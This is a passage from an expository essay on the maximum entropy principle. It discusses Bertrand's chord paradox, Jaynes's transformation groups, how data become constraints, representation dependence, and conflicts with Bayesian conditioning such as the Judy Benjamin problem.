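*Inferring Microscopic Explanatory Structures from Observational Constraints via Large Deviations* (Ichiki, 2026) proposes basing the starting weights on symmetries of the measurement instead. It assumes that an observer knows only the measuring procedure, including which changes of reference or label would make no difference to it. These symmetries determine the reference measure before any data arrive. One then minimises relative entropy to that measure, subject to the observed constraint. In the simplest example, each event is labelled 0 or 1, and swapping the labels would make no difference. Each label therefore gets a weight of 1/2, and a particular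 set of N recorded labels gets 2⁻ᴺ.

An explicit procedure is useful, but label symmetry is weaker evidence than the symmetry of a cube. Mrs Y can swap the names of her two outcomes and get 1/2 for each, while Mr X can permute the names of his three and get 1/3. Ichiki says that the measure reflects the protocol and makes no assumption about the system. But several distinct events may produce the same label, and Ichiki handles this with an "uninformative prior over events". Choosing that prior raises the original problem again, for events instead of labels.

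### Bertrand's chord

The hardest test is a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1888. Draw a chord of a circle at random. What is the probability that it is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? A chord is longer than the side if its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre, and there are at least three natural ways to proceed:

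- Treat all distances between the midpoint and the centre as equally likely. Half of them are short enough, so the answer is 1/2.
- Treat all positions of the midpoint inside the circle as equally likely. The inner circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.
- Start from a point on the circumference and treat all directions as equally likely. The chord is long enough for 60 of the 180 degrees, so the answer is 1/3.

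Many writers thought this refuted the principle of insufficient reason. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives a weaker version of the principle, which requires only that the distribution stay the same when the circle is rotated. All three answers are consistent with this version, and so is every other number from 0 to 1.

Jaynes (1973) argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* that the puzzle has a single answer. Jaynes agreed that being indifferent between events is dangerous, because intuitions about which events are "equally possible" conflict, and proposed being indifferent between problems instead. Two people who face the same problem with the same information should assign the same probabilities. If the problem has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on anything the problem leaves unspecified. The changes that don't alter the problem form a transformation group, and one looks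 for a distribution that stays the same under all of them.

Jaynes pictured the chord as a long straw that someone tosses onto a circle on the floor. The problem doesn't mention the direction in which an observer faces, the size of the circle or its exact position. Each omission narrows the possibilities:

1. Because direction is irrelevant, the density of midpoints can depend only on their distance r from the centre.
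2. A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses any larger one around it, and the pattern of chords should look the same on both. This is possible only if the probability of a midpoint within distance r is (r/R)^q, where R is the radius and q is some positive number. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. The answer of 1/3 drops out here, because directions that are uniform for one circle would not be uniform for a smaller circle inside it.
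3. A straw can also cross two circles of the same size that are slightly offset. Observers of either circle should assign the same distribution, and this forces q to be 1.

So the probability is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched the prediction very closely. Jaynes explained that any other distribution would have to differ between nearby circles, and someone who can barely hit the circle can't control the straws that finely. The same reasoning applies to poker, where the problem doesn't mention the order of the cards before the shuffle. If the hands depended on that order, we would say the dealer had not shuffled properly.

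This is a real achievement, since it predicts frequencies from very little, but it doesn't use entropy. Shackel and Rowbottom point out that the paper contains no entropy calculation for any distribution, despite what its abstract suggests. The symmetries supply a measure, which one could use as the starting point for maximum entropy.

The more serious objection is that the symmetries can be interpreted in more than one way. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the same three requirements, concerning rotation, scale and position, lead to each of Bertrand's answers, depending on how the chord is chosen. Jaynes's third step assumes that a single straw can make a chord in two circles. If someone instead scatters darts evenly over the floor, and each dart inside the circle marks the midpoint of a chord, the darts inside stay evenly spread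 when the circle is turned, shifted or resized, and the answer is 1/4. If someone picks a point on the rim and spins a pointer there to set the chord's direction, the chord belongs to only one circle, and the answer is 1/3 for every circle.

Drory argues that the straw experiment doesn't independently confirm Jaynes's abstract reasoning, because that reasoning was a mathematical description of straw-tossing from the start. Drory also describes a simple experiment in which a symmetry argument succeeds with a different answer from Jaynes's. The criticism seems right because Bertrand didn't mention straws, though the 128 tosses are good evidence about how unaimed straws land.

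A milder defence of the principle of insufficient reason does not seek a single answer to Bertrand's original question. According to *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014), the principle is safe if the question is unambiguous and we apply the principle at the level where the randomisation actually happens. That is sound advice for anyone who knows the process, but it doesn't help someone who knows only that there is a chord, and a neutral rule is supposed to handle such complete ignorance. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, divides the attempted solutions into those that split Bertrand's question into several, as Louis Marinoff did, and those that find one well-posed question in it, as Jaynes did. Shackel argues that both fail.

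Jaynes acknowledged a limit to the method. In one problem, a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could stay the same under every change the problem allows.

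### Can entropy choose among the measures?

Shackel and Rowbottom argue that maximum entropy can't solve Bertrand's problem directly by selecting the most uncertain of all possible distributions over chords. The set of chords has no natural measure comparable to the length of a line segment, so one has to borrow a measure by matching chords to something else, such as distances, angles or points. Depending on the match, the probability of a long chord can be anything from 0 to 1.

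Some of these distributions have unbounded entropy, so no single distribution maximizes it. Shackel and Rowbottom consider whether the distributions with unbounded entropy might still all give long chords the same probability. For each one that gives long chords a probability above 1/2, another gives them a probability below 1/2, so the only value they could share is 1/2. But the same reasoning applies to chords shorter than half the triangle's side, and to chords between half the side and the full side. Three exclusive possibilities would then each have a probability of 1/2, which is impossible. Excluding unbounded entropies leaves uniform angles and uniform distances tied for the maximum, which brings back Bertrand's conflict between 1/3 and 1/2.

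Many of these distributions may seem contrived, and Shackel and Rowbottom allow that they may have no geometrical motivation. Excluding them would be reasonable, but it requires a prior view about which measures on chords are sensible, and maximizing entropy was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

### Equal weights on what was observed

Grünwald offers a more practical remedy for people without a natural measure. One option is to accept every possible measure and keep only the conclusions on which they all agree, but there are very few of these. If a die averages 4.5 and its opposite faces add up to 7, the bottom face averages 2.5 whatever the weights. But this only takes subtracting 4.5 from 7, and the probability of a six remains undetermined.

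Grünwald therefore suggests giving equal weights to the possible values of the quantity whose average one has observed. In Seidenfeld's example, that quantity is the number of spots, so its six values get equal weights whether the original list had six outcomes or fourteen. This gives the first set of probabilities, with .111 for a one. Grünwald proves that, under this procedure, predictions about any quantity that the observed one determines don't depend on the original list. The number of spots determines whether the face is even, so the prediction about evenness is the same for either list. It doesn't determine which of the three cases of a six occurred, and for questions like that Grünwald advises against using maximum entropy at all.

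The advice to abstain is valuable, and few other defences of the rule include it. The weakness is in the equal weights. If the observer averages the further detail as well as the spots, there are fourteen observable values, and the starting probability of a one drops from 1/6 to 1/14 before anyone has reported an average. Halpern and Koller describe a similar oddity, in which two agents with different sensors have not yet observed anything. If their sensors determine their starting weights, they may disagree about the distance to a tree, and each would have to change its estimate if they swapped sensors. Grünwald's procedure protects against arbitrary relabelling, but the choice of what to measure still affects the answer.

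### What a method can infer without depending on representation

Critics often present representation dependence as a special fault of maximum entropy. Halpern and Koller asked whether any other method avoids it. They call a method representation independent if its conclusions stay the same under every translation between descriptions that adds no logical information. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" is such a translation.

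The colours give a simple example of their argument. Suppose a method, given no information, assigns "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. "Red" could have been the only term in the vocabulary, so it must also get α, and so must "blue" and "green". If the colours exclude each other, "red, blue or green" has a probability of 3α. But that phrase is only a translation of "colourful", which has a probability of α, and 3α can't equal α when α is greater than 0.

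The general theorem concerns knowledge made up of certainties. From such knowledge, a representation-independent method can conclude that an event is certain or impossible when logic implies it. For any other event, it can conclude only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. When the knowledge includes probabilities, a method can go slightly beyond logical deduction. Halpern and Koller claimed in 1995 that this was impossible, given a mild condition about ignoring irrelevant information, but they corrected the claim after Jaeger found a counterexample. One permitted method, which has no apparent practical use, turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise only deduces.

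A further theorem shows that no method can assume independence by default, as the traveller did with rain and a rail strike for lack of any known connection, and also be representation independent. Because the maximum entropy rule satisfies strong system independence, the condition that singled out Shannon's entropy in the previous section, it must depend on representation.

These results partly help the defenders. A critic who wants definite probabilities from scant information can't object to representation dependence as such, because every rival method that supplies them has it too. Halpern and Koller think the results support the view that a choice of vocabulary carries information about the world, including the user's biases. But if so, the probability of .347 for a six comes partly from the list of faces, and defending that number requires defending the list.

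They propose a compromise that requires agreement only between descriptions the user considers reasonable. The user starts with a set of reference measures instead of one, and updates each by relative entropy. The traveller could start with every distribution that makes rain and a strike independent. Independence then remains the default, and later dividing rain into drizzle and downpours makes no difference. But the traveller no longer has a definite starting probability for rain.

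## Turning data into constraints

Even after we settle on six equally weighted faces, we can't apply the maximum entropy rule directly to a record of tosses. The record contains counts, such as 54 ones and 347 sixes in 1,000 tosses, but the rule requires a condition on the forecast, such as "the expected number of spots is 4.5". Getting this condition from the fact that past tosses averaged 4.5 requires what Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls a constraint rule. The usual one sets the expected value of a feature equal to its sample average. Uffink argues that Jaynes's justification for this is unsatisfactory, and that other ways of building constraints from the same data lead to very different probabilities.

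The usual rule, which sets expected values equal to observed averages, can be a strong constraint. If a coin lands heads in all three of three tosses, the expected share of heads has to be 1, so tails becomes impossible. Only one distribution satisfies this constraint, so maximising entropy has no effect. Few people would rule out tails after three tosses. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, gives heads a probability of 4/5 after three heads in a row and 301/302 after 300.

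### Jaynes's argument from likelihood

Jaynes defended the usual rule in 1979 with an argument from maximum likelihood, the method of choosing whichever parameter value makes the observed data most probable. Coughlan (2010), in *Maximum Entropy Distributions and Their Relationship to Maximum Likelihood*, treats the connection in a short tutorial. Suppose the probabilities have the exponential form exp(λf(x))/Z(λ) for some feature f, and the average of f over n tosses is f̄. The log probability of the whole record is then

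n(λf̄ − log Z(λ))

The derivative of log Z(λ) is the expected value of f, so this expression is largest when that expected value equals f̄. The multiplier that matches the sample average is therefore the one that makes the observed data most probable. For a die averaging 4.5, that multiplier is again 0.371.

The argument compares only distributions that already have the exponential form in f. Someone who starts with the square of the number of spots can use the same argument to defend matching the average square, which gives a different answer. So the argument supports the value of a constraint once the user has chosen the feature, but not the choice of feature.

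Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, finds a further gap. The λ that makes the data most probable need not be the most probable λ, which also depends on how plausible each value was beforehand. If π(λ) is the prior density, the most probable λ satisfies

expected value of f = f̄ + (1/n) · d log π(λ)/dλ

The last term shrinks as n grows, but it can matter in a small sample. Caticha calls Jaynes's conclusion "doubly wrong", because the feature has to be relevant and the correction negligible.

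Jaynes recognised the difference between a sample average and an expected value. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, quote a 1979 passage in which he says that an observed frequency cannot itself be a constraint on the distribution for a single trial. He argued there that fixing an expected value gives the same distribution, for large n, as Bayesian conditioning on an equal sample average. That is a reasonable defence when the sample is large.

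### Ten tosses and ten million

The number of tosses, n, multiplies everything in the likelihood formula, so it doesn't affect where the peak lies. An average of 4.5 gives a six a probability of .347 whether it comes from ten tosses or ten million. Yet a fair die averages 4.5 or more in about 4% of runs of ten tosses, and practically never in a run of ten million.

Other constraint rules take the sample size into account. One allows any expected value within two standard errors of the sample average. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, which is 1.71/√n for a fair die. Entropy falls as the expected value moves away from 3.5, so the solution has the permitted value closest to 3.5. Another rule uses Caticha's correction. For this table, the prior for λ is a normal curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes nearly fair dice the most plausible.

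| Number of tosses averaging 4.5 | P(six), average taken as exact | P(six), within two standard errors | P(six), with a prior on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .35 | .17 | .20 |
| 100 | .35 | .28 | .29 |
| 1,000 | .35 | .32 | .34 |
| 10,000,000 | .35 | .35 | .35 |

The two standard errors and the 0.1 don't come from the data, so these rules add assumptions. But treating the average of ten tosses as exact is also an assumption, and a much less plausible one.

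The habit of fixing expected values comes from statistical mechanics. As Shalizi recounts in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, physicists can replace the Boltzmann distribution, which fixes the actual value of a quantity such as energy, with the Gibbs distribution, which fixes only its expected value and is much easier to calculate with. The substitution is harmless for a gas because the two distributions have practically the same entropy per particle when the number of particles is very large, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a small number of trials, such as ten tosses of a die.

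One defence is that the rule correctly answers a different question. According to *Maximum entropy method* (2015), replacing an expected value with a sample average turns a question about the die into one about a random draw from the sample, whose expected value is the sample average by definition. This is right about the average, but the rest of the distribution is wrong in an example from Porta Mana's *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus* (2017). If two tosses of a die average 5, neither can have been a one, because the other would have needed nine spots, yet the maximum entropy distribution gives a one a probability of .02. It also gives a six .48, although Porta Mana would still give it about 1/6 on a third toss.

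Porta Mana works out when the usual rule is a fair approximation by comparing it with a Bayesian model. The model's prior density for the long-run frequencies q is roughly proportional to exp(L·H(q)), so a larger L means a stronger initial belief in nearly equal frequencies. The model's forecast approaches the maximum entropy distribution when L is large and the number of tosses is much larger than both L and the number of possible outcomes. If L is much larger than the number of tosses, the data hardly affect the forecast. Porta Mana concludes that maximum entropy is an approximation to one particular model rather than a principle.

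### Which feature to fix

A larger sample gives a more precise average, but it doesn't tell the user which average to fix. Suppose a three-sided die has shown ones in half of ten million tosses, twos in a tenth and threes in the remaining 40%. Sampling error is negligible, and the usual constraint rule gives these answers:

| What the user fixes | Value in the sample | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Entropy |
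|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | .333 | .333 | .333 | 1.099 |
| Average number of spots | 1.9 | .385 | .331 | .285 | 1.091 |
| Average square of the spots | 4.5 | .352 | .336 | .311 | 1.097 |
| Average cube of the spots | 12.1 | .330 | .332 | .337 | 1.099 |
| Frequency of "2" | .1 | .450 | .100 | .450 | 0.949 |
| Average spots and frequency of "2" | 1.9 and .1 | .500 | .100 | .400 | 0.943 |

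Two people can calculate correctly and still make predictions that don't match the tosses. One fixes the average number of spots and expects a two about a third of the time, though twos made up only a tenth of the tosses. The other fixes the average cube of that number and expects threes slightly more often than ones, though ones were more common.

Entropy doesn't determine which feature is best. Each solution's average log loss on the recorded tosses equals its entropy, because −log p depends only on features whose averages match the sample. Among these solutions, higher entropy therefore means a worse fit to the record, and fixing nothing gives the highest entropy. Features can instead be compared by the likelihood of the record under each solution. In 100 tosses with these frequencies, the sequence is about 1.5 million times as probable under the solution that fixes the frequency of "2"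 as under the one that fixes the average number of spots. Someone who knows only the average can't make this comparison.

The constraint can be a statistic other than the average. *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) considers the sample median as an alternative to the sample mean. Suppose the tosses of Jaynes's die have a median of 5 as well as an average of 4.5. If only the median is fixed, fives and sixes together must have a probability of at least 1/2. Maximising entropy then gives five and six a probability of .25 each and the other faces .125 each. Fixing only the average gives a six a probability of .347.

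*The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) argues that reducing ten measurements to their average blatantly violates the instruction to use all available information, because the measurements also contain information about the variance and higher moments. This is a fair complaint against anyone who claims to have used all the data, but obeying the instruction in full leads to the last row of the table, where the solution copies the observed frequencies. For a six-sided die, five suitable features are enough to do this. After ten tosses, copying the frequencies would give zero probability to any face that hasn't come up.

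The user therefore has to leave out some of the information. In *the principle of maximum entropy*, a LessWrong discussion of Uffink's papers, one commenter warns that fixing thousands of averages from a few hundred observations would overfit, so the distribution would reproduce accidents of the sample. A defender replies that the rule is not at fault if people claim to know averages that they don't. The response to the defender is that people who build statistical models from data never know any average with certainty.

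Someone could justify leaving out the frequency of "2" by believing that the average number of spots is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it is all one needs to know from the data for prediction. Porta Mana shows that this is a strong belief, because anyone who holds it must ignore the frequency of "2" even after learning it from the same tosses. People who use maximum entropy normally add a constraint when they learn another average, so they can't have believed that the original one was sufficient.

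### Any positive distribution can be the answer

A short proof shows why the trick that Shalizi mentioned, using log f as a feature, works. Let q be any distribution that gives each outcome a positive probability. Choose log q(x) as the feature and require its expected value to be

Σ q(x) log q(x) = −H(q)

Now let p be any distribution that meets this constraint, so that Σ p(x) log q(x) is also −H(q). Then

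D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(q) − H(p)

Relative entropy is positive unless p and q are the same, so q is the unique maximum entropy solution. The proof requires positive probabilities because log 0 is undefined.

Adding a constant to the feature does not change the result, so for the distribution (.5, .1, .4) one can add log 10 to each log probability. A one then scores 1.609 points, a two scores 0 and a three scores 1.386, and the required average is 1.359. Maximising entropy under this constraint returns exactly (.5, .1, .4), but a reader who saw only the scoring system might not notice that it was chosen to produce that answer.

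Data limit the trick if the user has to follow the usual constraint rule, which requires the expected value of log q to equal its sample average. Then q can be a solution only if its average log loss on the sample equals its entropy. Every row in the table passes this test. The distribution (.2, .2, .6) fails, because its log loss on the sample is 1.170 and its entropy is 0.950. The user therefore can't obtain every distribution from the same data, but can still choose between forecasts that give a two probabilities as different as .331 and .100.

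The modest reading of the rule still holds, but maximum entropy alone can't make a distribution neutral, because every positive distribution has maximum entropy under some constraint. Excluding contrived features doesn't solve this problem, since the number of spots, its square and the frequency of "2" are all ordinary features.

### When a constraint expresses knowledge

Caticha accepts much of this criticism but blames the misuse of constraints, not the method. The same formula, "the expected value of f is F", can represent four states of knowledge:

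| Caticha's label | Does the user know that f is relevant? | Does the user know its expected value? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Impose the constraint |
| B | Yes | No | Treat the value as unknown and estimate it |
| C | No | Yes | Impose the constraint, without expecting reliable predictions |
| D | No | No | Ignore it |

A gas in thermal equilibrium belongs in row B. We know from physical theory that energy is the relevant feature, but we don't know its exact expected value. Maximising entropy gives a family of distributions with one unknown multiplier, which a thermometer reading can determine. Even then, energy is enough to answer some questions, such as what the temperature is, but not others, such as where a particular molecule is.

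A set of numbers with no other background belongs in row D. Caticha points out that anyone who knows the numbers also knows their squares, their cubes and every other function of them, and has no reason to prefer one average to another. Caticha says the method gives no answer here, because there is no constraint to impose. The exception is a question about f itself, for which the expected value of f is clearly relevant. Caticha also traces the Friedman–Shimony paradox, a supposed conflict with probability theory, to treating a row D case as a row B case.

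The scheme is a good guide to what a user needs to know, but it has significant limits. Jaynes's die seems to belong in row C, if its average comes from a very long run and nothing singles out the number of spots as relevant. Then .347 is the best prediction from limited information, but there is no guarantee that it is a good one. The scheme also provides no general way to tell whether a feature is relevant. Caticha says this has to be decided case by case, and cites Jaynes's suggestion that whatever experimenters fail to reproduce must be irrelevant to a result they can reproduce.

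### Allowing for uncertain values

Caticha's earlier *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference* proposes a division of labour in which sample averages call for Bayes' theorem and expected values call for maximum entropy. Foley and Scharfenaker develop a similar division. Observations affect the result through the likelihood, while theoretical or experimental knowledge of expected values affects the prior. The prior favours high entropy and penalises departures from the constraint, with a tolerance that determines how severe the penalty is. If p̂ stands for the observed frequencies and N for the number of observations, the posterior density of candidate frequencies q is proportional to

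exp(H(q) − penalty(q) − N·D(p̂‖q))

The result now depends on the number of observations. For the three-sided die, suppose ten tosses give frequencies of .5, .1 and .4 and there is no theoretical constraint, so the penalty is zero. The most probable q is (.488, .114, .398), which is much closer to the observed frequencies than to (.385, .331, .285), the distribution obtained by fixing the average. With more tosses, q moves even closer to the observed frequencies.

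A constraint needs a tolerance whenever the theory behind it holds only approximately. In linear regression, an exact constraint would require every observation to lie on a straight line, which real data almost never do. Foley and Scharfenaker also apply the method to Adam Smith's theory that competition pulls firms' profit rates together, using the theory for the constraint and balance sheets for the observations. If users don't know the tolerance, they have to supply a prior for it, which makes the assumption explicit but doesn't remove it.

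In *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005), which predates the paper of the same title by Ferro and colleagues, Cheeseman and Stutz replace the single value of a constraint with a probability distribution over its possible values. They recount that Jaynes considered three ways to handle an uncertain average: ignore the uncertainty, carry it through to the answer, or add a constraint on the variance. Jaynes dismissed carrying it through as ad hoc, but Cheeseman and Stutz argue that the laws of probability require it. They reject the variance constraint because uncertainty about an average is not a property of the faces' probabilities.

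For the three-sided die, one can write the solution explicitly for any expected value μ:

p₂ = (√(4 − 3(μ − 2)²) − 1)/3, p₁ = (3 − μ − p₂)/2, p₃ = (μ − 1 − p₂)/2

With ten tosses that average 1.9, values of μ within one standard error run from about 1.6 to 2.2, and the probability of a one falls from .55 to .24 across that range. With 1,000 tosses and the same average, it falls only from .40 to .37. Reporting these ranges is clearly better than reporting .385 in both cases.

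It doesn't correct a poor choice of feature, however. For values between 1.6 and 2.2, the formula keeps the probability of a two between .29 and .33, although twos made up only a tenth of the tosses. More data narrow the range around .331, so the user becomes more confident in a figure far above the observed frequency. Cheeseman and Stutz acknowledge that there is no good reason to believe their predictions without good reason to believe that the set of constraints is complete.

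## Updating on new evidence: where the rule and Bayesian conditioning part

Bayesian conditioning takes in new evidence by setting the new probability of a hypothesis to its old probability given the evidence. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and reports only that the result is odd. Conditioning removes the even faces and rescales the rest, so 1, 3 and 5 get a probability of 1/3 each. Maximising entropy gives the same answer if the report becomes a constraint that the odd faces have a total probability of 1. In the 1980s, Teddy Seidenfeld proved more generally that the two methods agree if the starting probabilities are equal and every constraint makes some event certain.

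The agreement extends to unequal starting probabilities if one minimises entropy relative to them. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, use this to derive Bayes' rule as a special case. They start with a joint distribution over an unknown quantity and the data it might produce, and require the observed data to have a probability of 1. The distribution closest to the starting one that meets this constraint keeps the old probabilities of the unknown quantity given those data, as conditioning does.

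### An odd roll

Maximum entropy and Bayesian conditioning can disagree when an earlier constraint also applies. Suppose a die has an expected value of 3.5, so maximum entropy initially assigns each face a probability of 1/6, and we then learn that the roll was odd.

| | P(1) | P(3) | P(5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | .333 | .333 | .333 | 3.0 |
| Maximum entropy, keeping the constraint | .216 | .318 | .466 | 3.5 |

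Conditioning gives a distribution that violates the original constraint that the expected value is 3.5. If we had learned instead that the roll was a 3 or a 4, conditioning would have given each a probability of 1/2. The expected value would have stayed at 3.5, so conditioning would have agreed with maximum entropy.

The order of the information also affects the maximum entropy result, though it never affects the result of conditioning on two events. Someone who learns that a die roll is odd and then imposes an expected value of 3.5 assigns a five a probability of .466. If they impose the expected value first and then update only on the roll being odd, the probability is .333.

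Giffin and Caticha argue that this isn't a defect, because the same constraints can convey different information in a different order. They say the user has to decide whether the old constraint still holds. If 3.5 was the die's long-run average, it remains so, but the expected value of this roll is now 3. If the figure came from someone who had already seen that the roll was odd, it describes this roll and we should keep it.

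Their example is a factory that makes badly loaded dice, on which a 2 is on average twice as likely as a 5. A customer who buys one die and tosses it should let the tosses override the factory average, because that die may be unusual. An engineer who tosses randomly chosen dice to describe the factory's whole output should impose the average and the data together.

A simpler version with coins shows how much this decision matters. Suppose the factory's coins have an average chance of heads of .6, and every chance from 0 to 1 had equal weight before anyone knew that average. After one toss lands tails, the customer's expected chance of heads falls to .41, while the engineer's stays at .6 because the method requires it.

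The distinction is sensible, but it means the method is not mechanical. Entropy cannot determine whether a constraint no longer applies. To decide that, the user has to know what the constraint described and where it came from.

### Treating a constraint as evidence

We might try to avoid the choice by treating the constraint itself as an event. "The expected value of this die is 2.5" would then have a probability, and we could condition on it like any other evidence. In 1971, Friedman and Shimony worked out what that probability would have to be.

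Take the three-sided die from the previous section. With no information, each face has a probability of 1/3. If we then learn the expected value, maximising entropy gives these probabilities for a two:

| Expected value | 1 or 3 | 1.5 or 2.5 | 1.9 or 2.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(two) | 0 | .268 | .331 | .333 |

The probability of a two stays at 1/3 if the expected value is 2 and falls otherwise. This conflicts with conditioning, which requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold after the evidence arrives, each weighted by how likely that evidence is. Since any expected value other than 2 would lower the probability of a two, the average can be 1/3 only if the expected value is certain to be 2.

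For conditioning to match the maximum entropy rule, a person must be certain beforehand that the expected value is 2, the value that equal probabilities imply. Someone who thought every expected value from 1 to 3 equally likely would have to start by giving a two a probability of .236, rather than the rule's 1/3. In 1973, Shimony extended the result to any feature that takes at least three different values. Caticha describes a version from physics in which someone who knows nothing about a system's state would have to be certain that its temperature is infinite.

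In Jaynes's die example, the reported number is an average of past tosses. A Bayesian who regards the order of the tosses as irrelevant is using what statisticians call an exchangeable model. Seidenfeld proved that no exchangeable model always predicts the next toss by maximising entropy subject to the average so far.

A single toss of the three-sided die shows the difficulty. If it lands on one, the average is 1 and the rule predicts another one with certainty. Likewise, if it lands on three, the rule predicts another three. A two can therefore come second only if a two came first, and then its probability is 1/3. Since the probability of a two on the first toss is also 1/3, the probability of a two on the second toss is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. But the probabilities for the first and second tosses must be equal if order is irrelevant. Waiting for more tosses doesn't help, because the average of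 a long run settles at the die's expected value, and Friedman and Shimony's argument then applies.

These arguments assume that people have probabilities for what a constraint will turn out to be. Friedman and Shimony thought that denying this was a promising reply, and Jaynes agreed that such probabilities were not well defined. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, therefore give an argument that doesn't need them. They call an updating method deceptive if there is an event whose probability falls whenever the method changes anything.

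Suppose Ann gives a two a probability of 1/3 and is about to learn the die's expected value. She considers it fair to stake $1 on a two at odds of 2 to 1. She then learns that the expected value is 2.5, her probability for a two drops to .268, and she considers it fair to stake $2 against a two to win 73 cents. If a two comes up, she wins $2 and loses $2. If not, she loses $1 and wins 73 cents. For every expected value other than 2, she will break even if a two comes up and lose money if it doesn't, and she could have worked this out before hearing the number.

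Gaifman and Vasudevan show that some cases are less serious. If the three faces had 1, 2 and 4 spots, no event would be sure to lose probability, and Ann would be safe from this pair of bets. Shimony's objection would still apply, since it requires only three different values.

Caticha replies that the argument mistakes partial knowledge for complete ignorance. Anyone who considers only the possible averages of the number of spots has already singled out that quantity. If we relabel the faces so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1, and consider the possible averages of the new labels, the face with one spot loses probability instead of the face with two. Someone with no reason to prefer either labelling has no constraint to impose and should keep the probability of two spots at 1/3, while someone who knows that the number of spots matters should set it below 1/3 from the start.

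This removes the contradiction, but it requires accepting that knowing which average is relevant is already information about the die, and should change the probabilities before anyone reports the average's value.

Gaifman and Vasudevan give an example with a six-sided die. Whatever the average number of spots, the rule gives faces 2 to 5 a total probability of at most 2/3. For Jaynes's average of 4.5, the total is about .60. If we swap the labels 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6, and fix the average of the new labels instead, the rule gives the same four faces at least 2/3. If the choice of average is arbitrary, a person can decide which way to bet by choosing which average to ask for.

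### Judy Benjamin

Constraints on conditional probabilities cause similar difficulties. Van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981) adapts an example from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a Blue Army soldier, is lost during a war game. The territory has four parts: a headquarters area and a second company area for each of the Blue and Red armies. She gives each part a probability of 1/4. A duty officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the headquarters area. The radio then fails, and she must work out how likely it is that she is in Blue territory.

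Let r be the new probability of Red. Relative entropy to the starting probabilities is then

r log 2r + (1 − r) log 2(1 − r) + 0.131r

The first two terms measure how far the split between Red and Blue departs from half and half. The last term comes from dividing Red in the ratio 3 to 1 instead of equally, and it shrinks with r, the probability of Red. With r = .5 the total is 0.0654. Lowering r slightly reduces the last term by more than it increases the other two, and the total reaches its minimum of 0.0633 at r = .467. The resulting probabilities are .351 for the Red headquarters area, .117 for the Red second company area and .533 for Blue.

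Most people expect Blue to stay at .5. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, report that van Fraassen polled seminars and conference audiences informally, and that they overwhelmingly gave this answer. The officer commented only on where Judy would be if she were in Red territory. Yet almost any such comment makes Blue more likely:

| Odds of headquarters to second company area, if in Red | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 99 to 1 | Certainly headquarters |
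|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Blue) | .500 | .533 | .578 | .654 | .667 |

Reversing the odds gives the same figures, so Judy could predict, before hearing the odds, that the message would either raise the probability of Blue or leave it unchanged. Van Fraassen jokes that this is wishful thinking, since she becomes more confident of being in friendly territory as the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters rises. Seidenfeld proved that this one-sided shift is a general feature of minimising relative entropy under a constraint on a conditional probability.

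Gaifman and Vasudevan retell the story with a bag of apples and pears, some of them expensive. If Abe learns that three-quarters of the apples are expensive, the rule slightly raises the probability that the next fruit is a pear, to .533. If he learns instead that three-quarters of the pears are expensive, it raises the probability of an apple by the same amount. This is hard to accept, because what Abe happens to ask about does not affect what is in the bag.

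The best argument for accepting the shift comes from Peter Williams, who wrote to van Fraassen about the example. As the odds become extreme, the message approaches the statement that Judy is not in the Red second company area. Conditioning on that statement removes one of four equally likely areas, and two of the three that remain are Blue, so the probability of Blue becomes 2/3. The rule's answer approaches the same value. A method that always left Blue at .5 would have to jump to 2/3 once that area was ruled out completely. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of a justification for the rule.

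Grove and Halpern answer by applying conditioning to a larger set of possibilities, which includes the officer's beliefs as well as Judy's location:

1. The officer has probabilities for the four areas. Judy doesn't know them, and she starts with a uniform distribution over all the combinations.
2. The message truthfully reports one feature of those beliefs, the probability of the headquarters area given Red. The officer would have reported this feature whatever its value.
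3. Under Judy's uniform distribution, the officer's division of Red is independent of the probability he gives to Blue, so a report about the first is no evidence about the second.
4. Judy trusts the officer, so her own probability of Blue is the average of the values that his might have.

Judy's probability of Blue then stays at .5 for every possible message, including the message that she is almost certainly in the headquarters area if she is in Red. In this model, such a message differs from ruling out the Red second company area. Ruling out that area removes half of Red and none of Blue, whereas the officer could have the same view of how the probability divides within Red whether or not he thinks she is in Red.

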